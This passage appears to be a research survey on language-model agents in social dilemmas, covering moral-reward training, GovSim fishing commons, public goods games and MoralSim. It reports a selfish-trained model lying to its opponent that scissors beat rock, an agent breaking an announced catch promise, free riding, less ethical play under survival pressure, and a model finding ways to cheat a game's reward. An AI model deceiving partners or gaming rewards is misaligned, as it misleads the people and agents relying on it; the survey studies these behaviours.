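In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the game reward until episode 500 and then switched to a moral reward. The model unlearned its selfish strategy and became more cooperative. A developer could therefore correct learned selfish behaviour without starting again from the original model.

This kind of retraining works only if the model sometimes cooperates. PPO learns from the answers the model gives, so a model that defects in 999 out of 1,000 rounds provides very few examples of cooperation to reward. Longer or stronger selfish training could make defection harder to reverse.

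The opposite order matters at least as much, because a company might train a model on moral rewards and then on a task that rewards selfishness. Piche and colleagues started with models that had some tendency to cooperate, though not from training on moral rewards. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, without naming the game and with the two actions labelled A and B. All the models initially scored higher than constant mutual defection would have given them. As each trained against itself on its own game reward, its play drifted towards defection. The cooperative tendencies from ordinary training did not survive, and it would be optimistic to assume that those from moral rewards would do much better.

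### Testing the model on other games

To see whether the training carried over, Tennant and colleagues tested the models on five matrix games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and Defective Coordination. The last two are coordination games. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Defective Coordination, both do best if both choose the action that would count as defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

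They measure moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward a model could have earned and the reward it did earn. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting lowers the two players' total by 2 whatever the partner does. Under the utilitarian reward, a model that defects in half of the rounds therefore has an average moral regret of 1 per round, and one that always cooperates has zero moral regret.

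Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral strategies carried over to several of the other games. The conclusions we can draw from this about principles depend on the game. The table shows the two players' total payoff, using typical payoffs for each game.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates | Move that maximises the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | cooperate |
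| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 8 | 3 | 2 | cooperate |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | cooperate |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 0, 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | match the partner |

In the first three games, a model that cooperates out of habit behaves exactly like one that adds up the payoffs, so either could produce low utilitarian regret. Defective Coordination distinguishes the two, because a utilitarian model should defect if it predicts that its partner will defect, and habitual cooperation would then reduce the pair's total payoff by 8 points. Bach or Stravinsky also helps distinguish them, because no single action is best against every partner.

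Changing the payoffs can't test the deontological model in the same way, because its norm depends only on the partner's last move and the action labelled as defection. A model that always cooperates therefore has no deontological regret in any of the five games. In Defective Coordination, however, the norm no longer protects anybody. After a round of mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1, it forbids both players to move to the outcome that gives each of them 4. A person who understood why it is wrong to exploit a cooperative partner would see that the reason doesn't apply in this game.

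An and Du (2025) object in *MoralReason* that the training and test games are too similar to prove that the model generalises. The objection is fair because all five games have two players with two actions each, and a model could do well on most of them by learning which action in such a payoff matrix usually counts as cooperation.

### Labels and payoffs

A model might also learn an even simpler rule, to always answer "action1". Researchers can test for this by swapping the meanings of the two answers. A model that has learned the rule will still say "action1" and will now defect, while a model that reads the payoffs will switch answers. Rearranging the payoff matrix in the prompt helps to detect a related shortcut, choosing whichever action appears in a certain position.

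Action labels can strongly affect models that have had no moral training. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, on increasingly disguised versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time as long as the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. Removing a hint about the equilibrium, describing the task neutrally and rescaling the payoffs made little difference. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an unsteady mixture of the two.

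A high cooperation rate under the original names is therefore weak evidence that these models chose based on the payoffs. Rewording a prompt is also a weak test if the new wording keeps the names. Tennant and colleagues avoided this problem by training with neutral names, but a neutral name can acquire a meaning during training.

Even when a model responds to the payoffs, the same action can follow from different motives. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two models on example answers instead of rewards. They generated the answers from a formula for what an agent values, which included a moral term for only one of the models. They tested both on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Both models always proposed an equal split. A selfish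 player may also offer half if it expects low offers to be refused, so an equal offer in this game does not show which formula a model was trained on.

### Cooperating with a model that doesn't

The utilitarian reward has the same weakness in language models as in Q-learners. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a game called Trust-and-Split to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to the utilitarian reward. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then each asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them.

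The pair does best by comparing hands honestly and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. Both players hold the winning hand equally often, so each earns an average of 50 a round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5.

| Pairing | Average reward of the first model | Average reward of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Two models trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
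| Two models trained on their own rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards against own rewards | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The cooperative models did almost perfectly together, but against a selfish model they earned less than selfish models earned against each other. The mixed pair still earned more in total than the selfish pair (68.1 versus 55), but a company whose model was bargaining with a selfish one would earn less if its own model were cooperative than if it were selfish.

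Piche and colleagues' remedy is closer to LOLA than to a moral reward. It uses the agent's recent results and the effect on the other agent to adjust how strongly training reinforces each answer, so that the model learns to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. Models trained this way earned 26.2 against the selfish model's 30.0, and 41.6 each when paired together. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

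Selfish training, which did not reward honesty, also taught models to mislead. A Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, sometimes told its opponent that scissors beat rock and that Qwen should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted the false claim, though it is a far larger model.

### From games to ethical questions

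Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tested whether training on the Prisoner's Dilemma affects how models handle ethical questions outside games. He trained three 2024 models, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, against Tit for Tat. One version supplemented the game reward with a deontological reward for the model's actions. Another added a score from 0 to 4, assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.6, for the model's moral reasoning.

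Singh then asked the models 200 questions from ETHICS, a set of short cases in which a model judges whether an act is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. He also gave them 30 stories with four possible actions each and scored their choices for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The results for the 27-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Correct answers on ETHICS | Unethical choices in stories (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
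|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.048 |
| Game reward only | 77.5% | 0.046 |
| Game reward and moral reward for actions | 66.5% | 0.035 |
| Game reward and score for moral reasoning | 66.5% | 0.032 |

Moral training lowered this model's score on the ethical questions by 11.5 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference on 200 questions, and later training runs showed a similar drop. The model still gave readable answers, so the drop came from changed judgments rather than formatting errors. Playing the game can't be the whole cause, because the version trained on the game reward alone hardly changed. The moral rewards may have made the model too strict, but this is a guess.

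The story scores, already near the maximum, improved slightly. The smaller models showed no comparable drop on ETHICS: Gemma-2-9B went from 81% to about 83%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to 63%. Singh also found that moral training made the largest model much harder to push into unethical choices with hostile instructions, although asking it to play a ruthless fictional character still worked fairly often.

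The Prisoner's Dilemma may be too easy for larger models, since Gemma-2-27B already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training. In one set of runs, Singh counted only 10 answers out of 3,040 that would have triggered the moral reward for actions. Such a rare reward had a surprisingly large effect, and Singh acknowledges that some property of rare rewards other than their moral content might be responsible. A control with equally rare but meaningless rewards would help settle this.

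*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports much more encouraging transfer, from a social dilemma to an economic simulation. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on example answers from the Red-Black Game, a group exercise with incentives like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then placed 100 copies of the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs, and told the copies to exploit others. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 21.6% for 100 copies of the original model under the same instructions.

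This is a large change in behaviour in a game the model had not practised. The paper also describes a disposition that reshapes the agents' beliefs, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the measure of the agents' identity started at −0.8 in both groups and moved by only 0.046 in the trained group. Successful trades are also a narrow test of morality, since two agents can trade successfully at the expense of a third.

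### Training on ethical questions directly

A designer can teach a model a moral theory without using a game. An and Du used 680 difficult scenarios, each with two options, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out which option utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would each favour. An and Du trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from 2025, separately on each theory. The model earned 3 points for choosing the favoured option and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could earn up to 2 more by using words associated with the theory in its reasoning.

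The researchers trained the model on 119 of the 171 scenarios in which the theories disagreed and tested it on 50 others. Their alignment score compares how well the model's choices fit each of the three theories, and the three scores always add up to 1.

| Theory used in training | Score for that theory before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
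| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian training generalized well to new scenarios. The deontological score peaked halfway through the 150 training steps and then declined. Training on virtue ethics lowered the score, so the best score came before training. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics and had little room to improve. They picked the best scores using the test scenarios, so the figures somewhat overstate the model's performance.

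Option order may also have affected these tests. In the evaluation set, deontology favours the first option 74.7% of the time and utilitarianism only 58.5%. This difference must come from scenarios where the theories disagree, so a model that always chose the second option in those scenarios would look more utilitarian than deontological. If the options kept the same order during training and testing, part of the utilitarian model's success could come from learning to prefer a position. Testing the model with the options reversed would show how large this effect is.

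The scenarios are far more varied than a payoff matrix, and the same theory recommends different kinds of action in different cases. But the model only has to describe what it would do, whereas in Trust-and-Split it has to deal with a partner who may be lying, and its choices affect what the partner does next.

None of the models trained on moral rewards here is among the most capable now in use, and a newer model may behave differently from an older one from the same company. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as its predecessor, GPT-4o Mini. The paper attributes such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models after pretraining on text. A moral reward that makes one model more cooperative may therefore have little effect on a model that already cooperates,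 as with Gemma-2-27B, or may have to overcome a stronger tendency to defect.

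## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

Tennant and colleagues trained their models, but most researchers who study language-model agents leave the model unchanged and add the result of each move to its next prompt. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in GovSim, where five copies of a model live off a shared resource and discuss how to use it.

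### One month on the lake

In the fishing version of GovSim, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out the catches and announces who took what. The agents then discuss the situation in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is dead for good.

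A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

Because the stock doubles each month, the group can catch half of it every month without shrinking it. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100. After 12 months, each agent has 120 tons. If each takes 15 tons instead, only 25 remain, and the next month starts with 50. If they all tried to take 15 again, they would empty the lake, and each agent would end up with 25 tons in total.

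A single agent can still gain by overfishing. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. The lake then recovers only to 80 tons, and the group must catch 20 tons less the next month to refill it. If all five share that cut equally, each gives up 4 tons, so the overfisher gains 10 tons and loses 4.

During the game, the agents adapt only through what they read in their prompts. Each catch appears there as a number and isn't used as a reward to update the model, so no reinforcement learning takes place. The models' training data probably included texts about overfishing and the tragedy of the commons. If the fish stock survives, this shows how a model behaves with a certain prompt, but not that cooperation would last if the agents kept learning from their own catches. Piche and colleagues trained models on the rewards the models earned in games, and those models drifted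 towards defection.

The length of the history in the prompt can affect how often agents cooperate. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no record of earlier rounds, but about 70% of the time with a record of 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in both cases.

### The models of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Only five of the 13 models in their main comparison ever kept the resource alive for 12 months:

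| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average total per agent (120 is sustainable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 32 |
| The other eight models | 0 | 20–24 |

An average of 20 means the group used up a full stock once and got nothing more. Most of the eight unsuccessful models did this in the first month.

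The reinforcement learners in the commons game also stripped their field, but after learning to harvest faster. The language models seem to have failed mainly because they did not work out how their catches would affect the stock. When Piatti and colleagues asked them in separate tests how much to take, without any group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test kept the resource alive much longer. This correlation doesn't prove that poor arithmetic caused the failures, because more capable models may be better at both the test and managing the resource.

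Discussion helped the agents limit overuse. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for four of the more successful models, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. However, the measure of overuse is crude. It counts one agent's catch as overuse only if that catch exceeds what the whole group could sustainably take, which is 50 tons from a full lake. Five agents could therefore wipe out the fish by taking 20 tons each, and no overuse would be recorded.

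The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units.

This is a large effect for one sentence, but the sentence also contained the sustainable amount, so an agent could simply use that number without any moral reasoning. Giving some agents only the number and others only the question would show how much each contributes to the effect.

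A selfish newcomer could also disrupt cooperation. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

### Newer models, easier and harder commons

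Several models can now sustain a simple commons among equals, though part of the improvement comes from easier rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. In the main results, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two smaller models sustained the pool for 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two.

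GPT-4o had succeeded in only about half of its GovSim runs, but here it succeeded every time without any discussion. The payoffs probably explain the difference. Borah's agents earn 1 point for every 3 dollars they take, but each also earns a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes 3 more dollars therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, for a net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from fish left in the lake until somebody catches them.

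Much of this success disappeared when one agent had more power than the others. Borah made one agent a king, who moved last and could take all of the resource that remained. With a king, GPT-5's groups never survived, o3's survived in two of five runs, and GPT-4o's survived in all five. When the last mover could take no more than the limit set for everyone else, GPT-5's groups always survived.

Greed alone doesn't explain the early collapses well, because a selfish king should wait to empty the pool. If the others leave 75 dollars, a king that takes 15 earns 5 points for the money and 15 for its share of the remaining 60 dollars, and the pool refills. It can earn those 20 points every round, whereas taking all 75 dollars earns 25 points once. GPT-4o's kings took little until the final round, which fits a patient selfish strategy as well as it fits a considerate one.

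Knowing the sustainable amount did not prevent collapse either. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test of this knowledge, yet its groups collapsed almost immediately under a king.

A closer variant of GovSim shows how much current models differ. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept the 100-ton lake, the five agents and the discussions, but each agent also needed 7 tons per round to survive, so the group needed 35 of the 50 tons it could sustainably catch. Across eight models with five runs each, the lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one survivor in 72.5% of runs, but only 52.5% of runs had no starvation.

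| Model | Runs in which the lake lasted | Runs in which nobody starved as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round, and the lake collapsed within about three. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished as a group, but some caught too little to live on, and on average fewer than two of the five survived. A healthy lake therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents managed it well.

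Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose to 75% overall, and from 0% to 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall gain is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

Laws hardly helped once the lake had shrunk so much that it could yield only 28 tons for a group that needed 35. The agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. In a controlled test, agents passed the same law 8% of the time when the ballot named the person it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis. Adding one sentence to the prompt could also raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so it would be hard to call this preference a stable value.

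Prompts can also help agents coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussions and the universalization hint from GovSim. Agents that predicted what the others would do and chose their best response collected 207 units in total. Agents that first worked out how to divide the task, and then took the share that fit their own role, collected 400. Predicting others accurately doesn't necessarily protect a commons, because a selfish agent's best response to restrained partners is to take more.

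Talk also does not guarantee that agents will do as they say. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies models that announce a catch before choosing one. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish and then caught five, reasoning that the total was still within the lake's limit. In another, it announced two and caught none, because it did not trust the others to stop. Counting broken promises would give both cases equal weight, although the agent took more than it had promised only in the first.

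All of Piatti and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, but real agents may face very different partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixed models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which players contribute to a common target and risk losing what they kept if the group falls short. Groups that combined Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-235B succeeded 9% of the time, while those that combined Gemini with Grok 4.20 always succeeded. A model's success with its own copies is weak evidence of how it would do in a mixed group.

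### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In GovSim, agents that could calculate the consequences of their catches generally cooperated better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in a public goods game when it compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. A member could spend a token to add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it.

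| Model | Average contribution | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

Free riding was common with the two o1 models, and o1-mini's output included the explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. But when o3-mini was run at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose with effort. The evidence is weak, because high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each. The differences between the o1 models and Llama could come from any part of their training, so the table doesn't show that reasoning causes selfishness.

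Higher contributions did not always lead to higher earnings. The high-effort version of o3-mini gave more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned about 37 tokens a round, compared with 40 for o1-mini. Its agents also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model, which may explain the difference, since each punishment costs the two agents involved a total of 4 tokens. In the human experiment that inspired the game, people also contributed heavily (18.3 tokens) and punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished.

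Newer reasoning models seem to adjust their behavior more closely to the game and to their partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, which responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. In a harmony game, where cooperating is also best for the individual, only the reasoning models cooperated every time.

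This helps reconcile the two sets of results, because a model that calculates well will find that an empty lake is bad even for a selfish agent, but also that a contribution to the pot returns less than it costs. The developer still matters a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% among 25 models playing the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Anthropic's models were all between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

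### When the ethical choice costs money

The lake has no moral labels. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, added them in a set of experiments called MoralSim, which presents a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game in one of three business settings:

- Two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
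- Two competitors choose between respecting and violating their users' privacy.
- Two manufacturers choose between a cheap, polluting process and a clean one.

In the privacy version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two companies that respect privacy split the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both do, a scandal reduces the total to 60 users, or 30 each. With 100 new users in an ordinary month, R is 50, T is 75, S is 25 and P is 30. (The game narrowly fails the third condition for a social dilemma, because taking turns at violating privacy would earn just as much as always respecting it.)

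Unlike in the public civility game, both agents would do better if both behaved ethically. But in their main tests, Backmann and colleagues used opponents that always cooperated or always defected, regardless of what the agent did. Ethical behaviour therefore cost the agent money in every round and could not bring later cooperation.

Each of nine models played 32 combinations of game, setting, opponent and survival rule, including a neutral version without a moral setting. Under the survival rule, a run ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold. The agents could not talk to their opponents and were not told what to aim for. The morality score is the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated, or the share of its money it contributed.

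| Model | Morality score, neutral | Morality score, moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

The moral settings raised every model's score, but no model behaved ethically throughout. The contract setting had the largest effect and the privacy setting the smallest. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the contract binds business partners, while the other two settings involve competitors. The order is ethically troubling because breaking the contract harms another player, whereas violating privacy harms users who have no way to respond.

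All the models behaved less ethically when their survival was at risk. They also cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. One reason is that a public goods game allows partial contributions, which GPT-4o often made. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that listing defection as one of two options may make it look acceptable.

The opponent's behaviour affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet most. It often stopped cooperating with a defector, which lowers its morality score, though many people would excuse this behaviour. An agent that always copied its opponent's last move would score about 50% overall, since half of the opponents always defect. Claude's 56% may therefore partly reflect reciprocity. Qwen scored 8%, so it usually exploited cooperators as well.

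Rewording the prompts changed the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only about 2 percentage points on average, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the exact wording. However, the rewordings kept the same moral setting, and that setting clearly did affect behaviour.

### Programs that play for everyone

Language models can also write the programs that control the agents, as in Gallego's version of Gathering. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) adds a second model to this method and uses it in Gathering and Cleanup. Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 still writes and revises the program. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a researcher, rewrites that model's instructions, feedback and tools, and keeps the changes that improve a chosen measure of the group's welfare.

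The feedback makes a large difference in Cleanup. A low average reward may mean that too few agents are cleaning for apples to grow, or that too many are cleaning and few are left to harvest. In earlier experiments, Gallego gave the writing model the group measures from the commons game as well as the average reward. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, while low equality suggests too much, because cleaners earn less. Gemini's programs earned 2.75 per step with these measures, compared with 1.79 without them.

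The researcher model improved on this approach further, and the kind of cooperation depended on the goal it received. These are the average results for Gemini's programs with ten agents in Cleanup, where each use of the cleaning beam costs 1:

| Goal | Group reward per step | Equality | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original set-up) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Highest total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
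| Highest reward for the poorest agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The programs assigned some agents to clean permanently when the goal was total reward, but most of the researcher's designs rotated the job when the goal was the poorest agent's reward. A program can rotate the job using each agent's number and a clock, so that agents 0, 1 and 2 might clean for the first 100 steps, then agents 9, 0 and 1. Rotation barely reduced total reward when Gemini wrote the programs, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them, the group's reward fell from 3.12 to 2.57.

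None of this requires cooperation to be in an agent's own interest, because all ten agents again run the same program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, a program that chose both players' moves to maximise their total payoff would pick mutual cooperation, even though either player could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting alone. Gallego describes cooperation in these experiments as the result of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

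When the program made some agents permanent cleaners, the poorest agent lost 211 points per episode. It would have scored 0 by standing still, so a self-interested agent would quit cleaning. Rotating the job is fairer, but an agent that skipped its turn would still avoid losing points for cleaning while the others kept the river clean.

The programs also have access to the whole map, while the reinforcement learners in the original games saw only part of it. The models revise their programs between games but not during them. These results show what a well-informed central planner can achieve in Cleanup, so they are more useful for designing a team with one owner than for predicting how agents with different owners would behave.

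A planner of this kind can also exploit flaws in the game. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. Some raised the reward by as much as 59-fold and also improved the social measures. Gallego found no cheating in the finished designs from the main experiments. Researchers could test whether the cooperation would survive individual incentives by letting one agent run a program written to maximise its own reward while the other nine keep the shared program.
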